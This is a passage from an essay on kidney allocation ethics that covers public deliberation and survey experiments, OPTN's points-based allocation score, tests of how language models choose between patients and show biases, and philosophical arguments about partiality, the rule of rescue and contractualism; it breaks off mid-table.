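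The group supported the new method and spent much of its time discussing who might lose out. One participant, Sara (the names are pseudonyms), objected that people who can tolerate 10 or 15 years of dialysis are punished for being healthier, because sicker patients keep overtaking them. Evelyn agreed that this was unfair but compared it to an emergency room, where a cardiac arrest is treated before her son's broken arm. She then imagined "Jane", who has been on dialysis for ten years and can still have a transplant eventually. Although Evelyn gave Jane a name and some history, she used the example to argue that patients like Jane should wait.

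The participants then voted on nine recommendations, five of which dealt directly with priorities and exceptions:

| Recommendation | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give epitope matching high but not absolute priority | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| Build in safeguards or flexibility to promote fairness | 28 | 0 | 3 |
| Allow people with seriously declining health to receive less well matched kidneys | 23 | 3 | 1 |
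| Treat deteriorating health as a priority | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Treat quality of life as a priority | 11 | 12 | 7 |

Each exception applies to anyone who meets its condition. Participants also suggested setting a threshold at which poor health earns a patient priority, or capping the share of kidneys for exceptional cases. Many could not support giving priority based on quality of life, because they saw no objective way to define or measure it. A vivid account of one patient's life would probably be most persuasive about quality of life.

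The Canadians had to produce written recommendations, which forces people to think in categories, so the comparison doesn't show that they are more principled than the Dutch. Slomp and colleagues also excluded anyone who had kidney disease or was close to someone with it. This removed most of the personal experience that might have drawn participants towards patients like themselves, along with what such people know about dialysis, although two patients spoke in the first session. A fairer test would ask two groups to vote on a rule, then vote again after hearing more. One group would hear about a single patient whom the rule excludes, and the other would hear the same facts about a category of patients.

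### A real transplant for a cat

Surveys could also mislead simply because people may not take imaginary patients seriously. Nobody can let survey participants allocate a human kidney, so Sullivan (2020) used cats in *Eliciting Preferences over Life and Death*. Cats often die of kidney failure, and a few American veterinary centres perform transplants using kidneys from shelter cats. The recipient's owner then adopts the donor cat. Money limits access to the operation, which costs $12,000 to $18,000. Sullivan told 311 people on Mechanical Turk that one of them, picked at random, would decide which of two real cats received $12,000 towards a transplant.

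Participants worked through tables of paired patients. In one, the first cat would live 6 months without the transplant and 24 months with it. The second would live 9 months without it, and its survival with the transplant rose from 24 months at the top of the table to 48 at the bottom. Participants marked the point at which they would switch from the first cat to the second, and the switching point reveals what they care about:

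- Someone who wants to add as many months of life as possible switches once the second cat would reach 27 months, because both cats then gain 18.
- Someone who wants the kidney to be in use for as long as possible switches as soon as the second cat would live longer than 24 months.
- Someone who always saves the patient who would otherwise die first never switches.

Participants answered four such questions about hypothetical cats and hypothetical people, then answered them again for the real transplant. In the real decisions, about 80 percent switched to the longer-lived cat when it had enough to gain, and only about 4 percent always chose the one that would die first. Participants also ranked five general rules. Forty percent ranked adding the most survival first, and 36 percent ranked using the organ longest first, even though that rule ignores how long a patient would live without a transplant.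 Some people apparently care about making good use of a donated organ as well as about the patients.

Many individuals changed their answers when the stakes became real, but these changes largely cancelled out, so the averages hardly moved. When ranking the rules, 46 percent gave a different order and 25 percent changed their first choice. In the tables, 83 percent moved their switching point at least once, and 26 percent moved it far enough to go from favouring total survival to favouring equality between the cats, or the reverse.

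Sullivan takes this to mean that the incentive mattered to individuals and that hypothetical answers are noisier. But the repeated kidney surveys found that people also change their answers when nothing is at stake, and Sullivan's participants never answered the same hypothetical question twice. The 83 percent is also less striking than it sounds, because an independent 36 percent chance of moving the switching point on each of the four questions would lead 83 percent of participants to move at least one. That could easily happen without a real cat at stake, since the tables are long and neighbouring rows differ by as little as a month.

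Sullivan also found that participants' answers about the real transplant predicted how they later divided money between strangers, while their hypothetical answers did not significantly improve the prediction. The estimates are 0.23 for the real answers and 0.14 for the hypothetical ones, each with a standard error of about 0.09, so they are not clearly different. Participants also made the real decisions closer in time to the decisions about money.

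The stable averages support using surveys to describe what a population thinks about survival times, but they give less support for modelling one person from one sitting. We can't tell from the experiment whether real stakes would weaken the effect of a story, because the cats had no names, pictures or histories. Showing half the participants a photograph of one cat would be an easy addition.

### Weights for the national lung score

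In all these cases, someone had to decide how much each fact about a patient should count. The American transplant network (OPTN) now does this openly, with numbers. Its board approved a framework called *continuous distribution* for all organs in December 2018, according to OPTN's *Update on continuous distribution of kidneys and pancreata*. Patients earn points for medical urgency, expected survival after the transplant, biological traits that make them hard to match, access to transplants, and how efficiently the organ can reach them. The network has allocated lungs by such a score since 2023. Children under 12 now earn points under the same system, so the separate queue that Sarah's parents fought no longer exists.

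The score is an additive model. Each factor has a weight and what OPTN's *Continuous distribution of kidneys and pancreata committee update* calls a rating scale, which sets how much preference a patient gets within that factor. The rating scale resembles an editing rule because it can make the first 100 miles of distance count for more or less than the next 100. This score determines who comes first, whereas Freedman and colleagues used the public's scores only to break ties.

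To help choose the weights, the network asked people to compare the factors in pairs. It did this for lungs in 2020, while it was developing the score, and for kidneys in early 2022. According to HRSA, each participant sees two factors and decides which is more important, all else being equal. In the standard form of this method, called the analytic hierarchy process, participants also say how much more important that factor is. Suppose someone considers waiting time twice as important as tissue match and four times as important as distance, and tissue match twice as important as distance. The weights are then in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, or 57, 29 and 14 percent. When a person's answers are inconsistent, the method finds the weights that fit them most closely.

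Boerstler and colleagues worked out people's weights from their choices between patients A and B, whereas the network asked about importance directly. Few people can say how important a factor is in general, because that depends on the amounts involved. Waiting time seems much more important than distance to someone who pictures ten years against ten miles, but not to someone who pictures ten days against 2,000 miles. A participant who never pictures a patient is also unlikely to be swayed by one, which is an advantage if patients' stories distort judgement and a drawback if they convey something people need to know.

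The exercise informs the committees about values, but the final weights also depend on other considerations. In October 2025, according to HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, preliminary analyses linked the new lung score to a rise in transplants that bypassed the official order of patients. The board responded with an emergency change to the score. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* states that the weight on efficient placement, which favours patients nearer the donor, rose from 10 to 15 percent and all other weights fell in proportion. For instance, the weight on surviving the wait would drop from 25 to about 23.6 percent.

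Small changes like these can reverse the order of two patients. In this invented example, each patient has a rating out of 100 for placement and another for everything else combined:

| | Everything else | Placement | Score with placement at 10% | Score with placement at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 50 | 40 | 49.0 | 48.5 |
| Second patient | 46 | 70 | 48.4 | 49.6 |

Before the change took effect, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), with the support of 17 other patient groups, protested that the network's own lung committee had unanimously opposed it. Its letter cites modelling suggesting that more patients would die waiting, particularly those hardest to match because of their blood type or short stature. RT Magazine summarises a study in the journal *CHEST* which similarly found that emphasising distance lowers the priority of patients with blood type O. The foundation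 also disputed the reason for the change, arguing that the problem of patients being bypassed had largely resolved itself for lungs.

In their letter, the patient groups based their case on categories and mortality rates rather than one person's story. The Lung Transplant Foundation later drafted more personal posts for supporters to share, which said that "every point represents a human life". Public comment on whether to make the change permanent ran until July 3, 2026.

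Kidneys have not reached that stage. The network has chosen the factors, collected the public's comparisons and modelled possible policies, but according to HRSA it still has to settle the score, publish a proposal for comment and put it to the board. In September 2023, the board also told the committees to consider how a new score would affect the number of donated kidneys that go unused. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) announced a pause in all new work on continuous distribution so that the network could first deal with organs allocated outside the official order. HRSA's *A Year in Review* says the pause will last until that corrective work is complete. HRSA expects a kidney score to take effect about 12 months after the board approves it. Until then, under the existing rules, A's two extra years of waiting still put A ahead of B for most kidneys.

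## How language models judge the same cases

Anyone can now describe patients A and B to a chatbot and ask who should get the kidney. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next, then trained further to follow instructions. Researchers can use a model as a judge, by asking for its own choice, or as a predictor, by asking what a person or a group would answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* that the two uses need different standards. For example, a model could choose B and also correctly predict that 53 percent of people's answers will go to A.

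### Nine models choose between patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the questions that McElfresh, Freedman, Boerstler and their colleagues had written for people. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their makers have all released newer models since, so the results may not hold for current ones.

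When nearly all people agreed, the models usually agreed with them. They picked the same patient as people did in Boerstler and colleagues' easy pairs. When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker.

The models differed more from people when these features conflicted. Dickerson and colleagues tested this with the eight profiles from Freedman and colleagues' survey, which combine age, drinking and past skin cancer. The two patients differ in age in 16 of the 28 possible pairs, and in drinking in 16. The table shows the percentage of choices in those pairs that went to the younger patient and to the lighter drinker. All figures are approximate because they are calculated from the win rates that Dickerson and colleagues report for the models and from Freedman and colleagues' fitted scores for people.

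| | Younger patient chosen | Lighter drinker chosen |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96 | 76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 86 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81 | 86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73 | 93 |

People gave somewhat more importance to age than to drinking. The DeepSeek models gave much more importance to age, while Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave more to drinking. Dickerson and colleagues stress that only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the eight profiles in the same order as people. But rankings can make small differences look large. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the profiles as people did and Gemma 3 did not, although the two models are within two points of each other in both columns.

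Dickerson and colleagues also contrast people, who make trade-offs, with models that let one feature decide almost everything. But the figures for people are averages, which may look like trade-offs even if each person lets a single feature decide, because that feature could differ from person to person.

The models' priorities also depended on whether they could see the earlier pairs and their own answers, as they normally could. When Dickerson and colleagues asked about each pair separately, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched to putting age strictly ahead of drinking. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever patient was labelled A when a young heavy drinker competed with an old light drinker in the same state of health.

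The order of the patients may also explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to prefer patients with *fewer* dependents. It chose them 65, 82 and 92 percent of the time in the three pairs where nothing else differed, but in all three, the patient with fewer dependents was patient A, who was described first. Describing B first changed which patient Claude chose more often in 5 of the survey's 14 pairs, and all 5 involved a difference in dependents. Claude may therefore have had little preference about dependents and leaned towards the patient described first.

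In Boerstler and colleagues' divisive pairs, most models often disagreed with most people's choice of patient. The models gave relatively more importance to years of life gained and working hours, while people gave more to waiting time and obesity. Weighing the factors as the models did would favour B in the opening pair, because B would gain more years and, in the full version, work longer hours. This disagreement is mild, since a model that always chose B would still match 47 percent of people's answers.

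### Coin flips and yes-or-no questions

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Dickerson and colleagues gave each model the 14 pairs 60 times. For the eight models with reported figures, 0.2 to 6 percent of a model's answers went against its usual choice, while 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority.

This compares one model with many people, and one person who answered 60 times would also give fairly uniform answers. In Boerstler and colleagues' repeated surveys, people departed from their usual answer on easy pairs at most 1 percent of the time. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would probably consult a single system repeatedly. If so, the same patients would lose every time, whereas different human judges would sometimes choose them.

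The models rarely chose to flip a coin when Dickerson and colleagues gave them that option, whereas people in McElfresh and colleagues' study chose it in 30 percent of their answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but much less often than people. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered somewhat differently when "flip a coin" was replaced with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", but no wording made indecision common.

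GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did flip the coin almost every time when Dickerson and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. But both often produced gibberish at that setting, so the coin flips were probably not a considered response to a hard choice.

The wording of a question can also affect a model's verdict in other ways. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which date from 2023 and 2024. The published version also covers GPT-4o, and newer models have replaced all four.

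The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a moral rule conflicted with the overall benefit, they favoured doing nothing even more than people did, a tendency psychologists call *omission bias*. In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", whichever action that implied, while people did not.

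If someone asks such a model whether the kidney should go to B rather than A, a "no" gives it to A, and if they swap the names, a "no" gives it to B. Asking the model to name a patient avoids this problem but removes the option of doing nothing, which questions about the waiting list often include. A model with a strong omission bias might leave Sheri Summers where she was on the list simply because moving her required an action, and this would look like fairness to the other children.

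### Stories, victims and irrelevant details

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested the identified-victim effect in 16 models between March 1 and April 10, 2026. In the main experiment, each model read either a short biography of a named person or statistics about a large group, then decided how much of $5 to donate. The table shows the average donations in dollars. The last column gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the model's answers.

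| Model | Individual | Statistics | Difference | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.72 | 3.12 | +1.60 | 1.55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.36 | 3.18 | +1.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 5.00 | 4.01 | +0.99 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.29 | 3.40 | +0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.00 | 4.13 | +0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B Base | 3.11 | 2.25 | +0.86 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.32 | 3.61 | +0.71 | 0.75 |
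| Grok 4 | 4.29 | 3.89 | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.00 | 4.90 | +0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.95 | 3.00 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.15 | 3.30 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.80 | 3.10 | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.27 | 3.95 | −0.68 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 1.40 | 3.00 | −1.60 | −0.70 |

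The last row is based on very few usable answers. Several of these models were already old when Raiyan tested them, and newer ones have since replaced the flagships, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Raiyan reports a pooled *d* of 0.22 and calls this about twice the human effect, which Lee and Feeley estimate at 0.10 for single victims. But a model that gives nearly the same answer every time has a small standard deviation, which makes tiny differences look substantial. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 gave only five cents less to the individual, but its *d* is −0.30. On average, the models gave the individual 27 cents more, compared with $1.24 more in the original experiment about Rokia.

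The same problem weakens Raiyan's conclusion that training a model to follow instructions strengthens the effect. *d* was 1.38 for the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 70B and 0.47 for the version without it, but the effect in dollars was almost the same ($0.99 and $0.86). The trained version mainly gave more consistent answers, although it might have given the individual even more if the limit had not been $5.

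Asking models to reason step by step raised *d* from 0.15 to 0.41 in another of Raiyan's experiments, but asking them to reason about lives saved per dollar eliminated the effect. So more reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce a story's influence, and the result may depend on what the model reasons about.

Raiyan's appeals differ in many ways at once, as the original appeals did, so the results don't show whether the name, the story or the number of victims mattered. The models' training data may also have included accounts of the original experiment. Raiyan reuses Rokia's name in a related test, and a model could give more to the statistical victims because it has learned that favouring Rokia is a well-known mistake. The paper was still under review, and it tested how models donate money, not how they choose between patients.

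Another bias is that people tend to rate someone who has been wronged as more moral than an otherwise identical person. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested for this in five models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking). In one story, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. In earlier research, people rated a victim's character about half a point higher on a nine-point scale. The models rated Lucia between 0.5 points (DeepSeek V3.1) and 1.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) higher when the classmate broke the iPad.

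Liu used only ten answers per model for each version, and results from one story about an iPad may not generalise. If Ruth's kidneys had failed because of a surgeon's negligence, these models might well rate her as a better person. Liu did not test whether they would also be more likely to give her a kidney.

Other details can affect a model's choices. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine models faced ethical dilemmas involving protected attributes, the personal characteristics on which discrimination is usually forbidden. All nine showed significant biases, but the direction varied with the model and the dilemma. Dickerson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sorin and colleagues in which socio-demographic details influenced models' ethical decisions.

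None of the kidney tests described here gave either patient a name, a photograph or a personal tie to anyone. Kinship would be awkward to test because a model has no relatives. Researchers could instead present the same two patients in two requests for advice, one from Ruth's brother and one from a stranger. If the model favours Ruth only when her brother asks, its advice reflects his partiality. They could also tell the model that it is advising the committee that writes the rules, since people judge favouritism more harshly in someone whose role requires impartiality.

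### Predicting a group's answers

Dickerson and colleagues tested whether models can learn to predict people's choices through *fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on new examples. They trained the models on the first 30 choices of each of 132 people from McElfresh and colleagues' survey, 3,960 in all, and tested them on each person's last 10. The four models were from 2024 and 2025 and mostly smaller than those in the other tests. The table gives the percentage of choices the models predicted correctly when people had to pick a patient.

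| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 74 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58 | 77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56 | 72 |
| Small neural network | – | 77 |
| Decision tree | – | 78 |

Before fine-tuning, the models predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance. Afterwards, the best model did about as well as two simple methods trained on the same choices. The fine-tuned models' input did not identify who had made each choice, so when two people disagreed about the same pair, a model had to be wrong about one of them.

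Fine-tuning also made the models choose coin flips, which none of the four had done before. But more than 60 percent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 percent of the flips people asked for. If people ask for a coin flip 30 percent of the time, a model that flipped at random would be wrong in about 70 percent of its flips. The models had therefore learned very little about when people are undecided.

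### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Some researchers hope to replace participants with simulated ones, for instance to find out cheaply whether Ruth's photograph would help her. Li and Ji (2026) argue in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* that realistic answers are not enough for this. Suppose a photograph raises the share of people who choose Ruth from 45 to 50 percent. A simulation that predicts 47 percent with or without the photograph is off by at most 3 points but misses the effect entirely. One that predicts 60 percent without the photograph and 65 percent with it is 15 points too high in both cases but gets the 5-point effect exactly right.

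Li and Ji tested this with an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages about climate change or none. Three small, cheap models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) predicted each person's beliefs, support for policies and environmental action on 100-point scales. Their predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, hardly worse than the 23 to 24 points for two ordinary regression models trained on human data. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

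Making the models' answers more realistic could make the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models examples from similar respondents, all three predicted individual answers better, but errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about action, the error rose from 8 to 44 points. Across countries, how well a model predicted answers was only weakly correlated with how well it predicted effects (0.10).

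The models also linked what people believe too closely to what they do. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 in the human data and 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's predictions. A similar error could matter for personal ties, because the students in Navarick and Moreno's study expected to favour a cousin more than they thought she deserved. Simulated students might give nearly the same answer to both questions, which would hide the difference.

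Li and Ji studied climate messages rather than moral judgements, and newer models may estimate effects better. In earlier studies they summarise, simulations often got the direction of an effect right but exaggerated its size. Simulated participants could therefore help researchers decide which versions of Ruth's story to test, but researchers would have to check the same model against real experiments on similar questions before trusting its estimated effects.

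### Predicting one person

Dickerson and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict one person's choices. They showed eight of their nine models (all but Claude 3.5 Haiku) 20 of a participant's choices and asked them to predict the other 20. With the examples, the models were right 51 to 64 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 58 to 64 percent, but GPT-4o fell from 61 to 57 and DeepSeek-V3 from 60 to 54. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 choices was right 77 percent of the time, and a small neural network 82 percent.

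The 20 choices therefore contained plenty of information that these language models did not use well. For predicting a particular person's choices from a few known features, a simple model fitted to that person's earlier choices is probably better than a language model, at least until newer language models do better on the same test.

A language model can use interview remarks that an additive model cannot, such as P14's about a child losing a parent. Evidence from personality research is modest. Li, Chen and colleagues report that when Peters and colleagues had GPT-4 conduct open-ended personality interviews, the results correlated at most 0.44 with standard measures. Personality is also a much broader thing to predict than a choice between two patients.

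Keswani and colleagues' interviews would be a good starting point for a direct test, although three pairs per person are too few. Researchers could interview people, collect their judgements on many pairs, and then give a language model each person's interview, 20 of their past choices, or both. They should also give the model a different person's interview, to check that it is learning about the individual rather than about kidney patients in general. The most useful pairs would be those where the person's stated reasons predict a change in judgement, such as showing P14 the opening pair with A's dependent removed. Researchers should also show some pairs twice, to measure how much the person's own inconsistency limits any prediction.

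## Should an AI reproduce these effects or aim at outcomes?

Suppose a hospital had a model that accurately predicted how Ruth's brother chooses between patients, including the extra weight he gives her. The hospital would still have to decide what an AI should do with it. The AI could follow his judgements as he makes them, or the judgements he would make without errors such as ignorance and bias. It could instead maximise some outcome, such as years of life. Or it could inform people and leave the decision to them.

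### Four policies for one kidney

Ruth is patient A, who looks after her father and would gain 10 years, while B would gain 20. With the invented weights, the facts in the opening table favour B by 0.2, and the brother's tie to Ruth adds 1.2 in her favour.

| What the AI does | Calculation | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the brother's judgement | −0.2 + 1.2 = 1.0 | A |
| Follows his judgement with the tie removed | −0.2 | B |
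| Maximises the patients' years of life | 10 against 20 | B |
| Also counts the dependent's benefit, valued at 12 years | 22 against 20 | A |
| Maximises the number of patients saved | 1 against 1 | Tie |
| Informs people and leaves the choice to them | None | Whoever they choose |

Aiming at outcomes therefore still requires someone to make a moral choice about which outcomes count, including whether to count benefits to a kidney patient's family. Counting only the patients' own years favours B, but A is favoured if the dependent's benefit also counts and is worth more than ten years. Since Ruth would live ten more years, each of those years would have to be worth more to her father than an extra year of life. That is hard to believe of one elderly father, but less so if the dependents were three small children.

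Correcting the brother's judgement is not straightforward either. B leads by so little that Ruth still gets the kidney if the brother's tie to her is worth more than two years of life. Asking him what she deserves, instead of what he would do, might reduce the tie's weight to the 0.54 estimated earlier, but the total would still favour her by 0.34.

Now suppose he learns that B spent three earlier years on dialysis, so B has waited six years and Ruth five. The waiting term changes from +0.3 to −0.15. The sum is 0.55 with the tie, so he probably still chooses Ruth, but −0.65 without it, which clearly favours B. An AI that corrects only his ignorance would give the kidney to Ruth, and one that also removes the tie would give it to B.

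### Correcting judgements for error

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. (In the United States, the official ranking would normally constrain such a choice.) Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose an AI that would predict what the surgeon would say if he were free of ignorance, confusion and bias. Justice Thurgood Marshall similarly argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

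To build such an AI, researchers would first fit a model to each person's choices, then run experiments to estimate how each kind of error changes the answers. To test for ignorance, they could give participants different amounts of information and see whose choices change. To test for confusion, they could show participants pairs of patients who differ in three, six or nine features. If a feature matters to someone only when the patients differ in nine, the person may have been overwhelmed, although Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that the feature's importance might really depend on the others.

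To reduce bias, researchers could hide features such as race from the judge. But a postcode can reveal a patient's race indirectly, so researchers would still need the race data to compare how often otherwise similar black and white patients get the kidney.

The surgeon would still make the decision. If the AI's judgement matched his, he could be more confident, and if it differed, he would have reason to think again or consult an ethics committee. The proposal uses corrected judgements to inform people.

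Someone still has to decide which influences are biases. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg list favouritism towards family and friends alongside racial and gender prejudice. They say they are not imposing an outside standard, because people already criticise one another for such influences, and they aim to "help them apply their own standards". This argument works well for race, which nearly everyone in their surveys wanted to exclude, but less well for family, because McManus and colleagues' participants thought worse of favouring a relative only when someone's role required impartiality.

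If Ruth's brother stands by his partiality on reflection, respecting his own standards means keeping the tie's influence on his judgment, while making him impartial means removing it. Żuradzki (2018) likewise argues in *The normative significance of identifiability* that we have to establish whether people's preference for identified victims is a bias before we can "debias" it.

### Why not leave every decision to people?

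Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, gives seven reasons why people might hand moral decisions to AI anyway:

- the decision has to be very fast;
- there are too many decisions for people to make each one;
- the moral choice is tangled up with a hard optimisation problem;
- the AI predicts consequences better than people do;
- a fixed procedure is more transparent;
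- people judge badly when they are tired, drunk or have a personal stake;
- automation costs less.

He does not claim that these reasons outweigh the risks. When speed is the reason, for example, nobody can review the decision before it takes effect.

In kidney exchange, it may not be fully possible to inform people and leave the choice to them. If an exchange has 20 places where either of two swaps could go ahead, and each choice is independent, there are more than a million combinations, too many for a committee to review. Software has to produce a shortlist, and if it uses no moral criterion, it may leave out the option the committee would have preferred. Whoever writes the program therefore makes part of the moral choice.

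Exchanges also show the case for transparency. A person who matches patients and donors might unconsciously favour some or take a bribe. People can test a program on thousands of invented patients, and nobody can bribe it. But this advantage shrinks if an official can overrule the program whenever a case seems special. Conitzer suggests allowing this only when a supermajority of human judges agrees. Under that rule, the judge who intervened for Sarah Murnaghan could not have done so alone.

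Many people would still rather make the decision themselves. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users. They often wanted AI to leave decisions to the human and to be impartial or neutral. Those wishes conflict when the human making the decision is Ruth's brother. The respondents were talking about AI in general, but most of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees were similarly cautious about AI in kidney allocation.

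### Reasons to distrust distance and feeling

The best-known argument against giving more to those close to us is Peter Singer's, in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). If you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond, you ought to wade in, even though it will ruin your clothes. Singer explains this with the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The principle doesn't mention distance, so a starving child abroad has the same claim to our help. Nearness may make us more likely to help, but that does not show that we ought to help people nearby first.

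One reply is that help used to be more likely to work when the person was nearby. Singer accepts this but thinks modern communications and aid organisations have largely removed the difference. A better reply for our purposes is that physical distance and personal relationships are separate considerations. Someone can agree that it doesn't matter whether a kidney patient lives next door and still think it matters that she is his sister. Singer's example also involves one particular child in plain view, so critics can say that it persuades by prompting the kind of reaction he asks us to distrust.

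Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on one person and neglects everyone else. He also argues that we feel it most easily for people who are attractive or similar to us. In his example, people who imagined Sheri Summers's feelings were not imagining the feelings of the children ahead of her on the waiting list. He would rather people cared about everyone's welfare and reasoned about how to promote it. Telling every child's story could extend empathy to the others, but it would make a waiting list of 95,000 people impossible to use.

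Proponents of *debunking* arguments go further and claim that a judgement is unreliable because of its source. Żuradzki reports that the psychologist Joshua Greene and others see no rational basis for distinguishing between identified and unidentified people, because the distinction comes from an automatic emotional reaction to those who are "up-close and personal". In an evolutionary version of the argument, our ancestors lived in small groups and could help only the people they met. Their feelings would have developed in the same way whether or not distant strangers mattered morally, so those feelings are poor evidence that strangers matter less.

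But evolution presumably also shaped our aversion to pain and our concern for children, and few people would give those up. In "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009), the philosopher Selim Berker objected that the brain science contributes little to such arguments. Calling a reaction unreliable because it responds to closeness assumes that closeness is morally irrelevant. That assumption is very plausible when the closeness comes from a photograph, but people disagree about it when the patient is a sister.

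### Stories as evidence

A judge can also learn useful facts from a story. The table for A and B records one elderly dependent, but not whether anyone else could look after Ruth's father. It records five years on the list, but not whether dialysis left her well enough to work or put her in hospital every month. A judge who changes his mind after learning these facts may have understood her need better, and an AI that removed the story's whole effect would discard that understanding.

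Stories can also show how features interact. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that many people would count having five children in someone's favour, but might not if that person had been convicted of child abuse. No fixed list of features will include every fact that matters in this way.

But stories give some patients an advantage unrelated to need. In *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, Verweij (2015) observes that people sympathise more easily with a nice-looking mother of two than with a less attractive, unemployed single patient with few friends to speak for him. He thinks that sympathy is indispensable in moral life, but that simply following it is often unfair when resources are scarce.

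A hospital could keep the information and reduce this unfairness by treating a story as a reason to look for a missing feature. If Ruth's paragraph says that nobody else can care for her father, the hospital can check this and ask the same question about B. It can then add "sole carer" as a feature for every patient and compare them without the paragraph. Some needs can't be recorded this way, because no questionnaire can capture how a particular person experiences illness. To learn about these, an interviewer or a language model could ask every patient the same open questions, though tests of language models suggest some models would also favour the more moving answer.

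### The rule of rescue

People often spend far more to save a particular person than to prevent a larger number of deaths. According to Żuradzki, the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this in 1968 with a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. Schelling expected a flood of donations for her, but hardly any if Massachusetts hospitals deteriorated without a new sales tax and slightly more people died.

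The bioethicist Albert Jonsen named this urge the *rule of rescue* in *Bentham in a box* (1986), where he compared people who assess medical technologies by their costs and benefits to the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to calculate the best course of action. In *The rule of rescue* (2003), McKie and Richardson describe the rule as the imperative people feel to rescue identifiable individuals facing avoidable death. They separate several strands, including a preference for identified over statistical lives, shock at the thought of abandoning someone, and a preference for saving lives over other benefits. They also ask whether duty or sympathy motivates the rule. An AI would have much more reason to respect it if people are responding to a duty than if they are only feeling sympathy.

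The rule gives no reason to choose A over B, because both are particular people facing death. It applies more directly to the choice between Sarah Murnaghan, whose name was widely known, and the older patients who would lose a small chance of new lungs if she joined their list.

### Could the person who loses accept it?

Some philosophers defend priority for identified people with *contractualism*, a theory T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's complaint is considered separately, so a very large number of headaches can never outweigh one death. The theory needs an extra rule for risks, and the philosopher Johann Frick supplied one in 2015 with an example about a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*,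 sets it out:

| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg |
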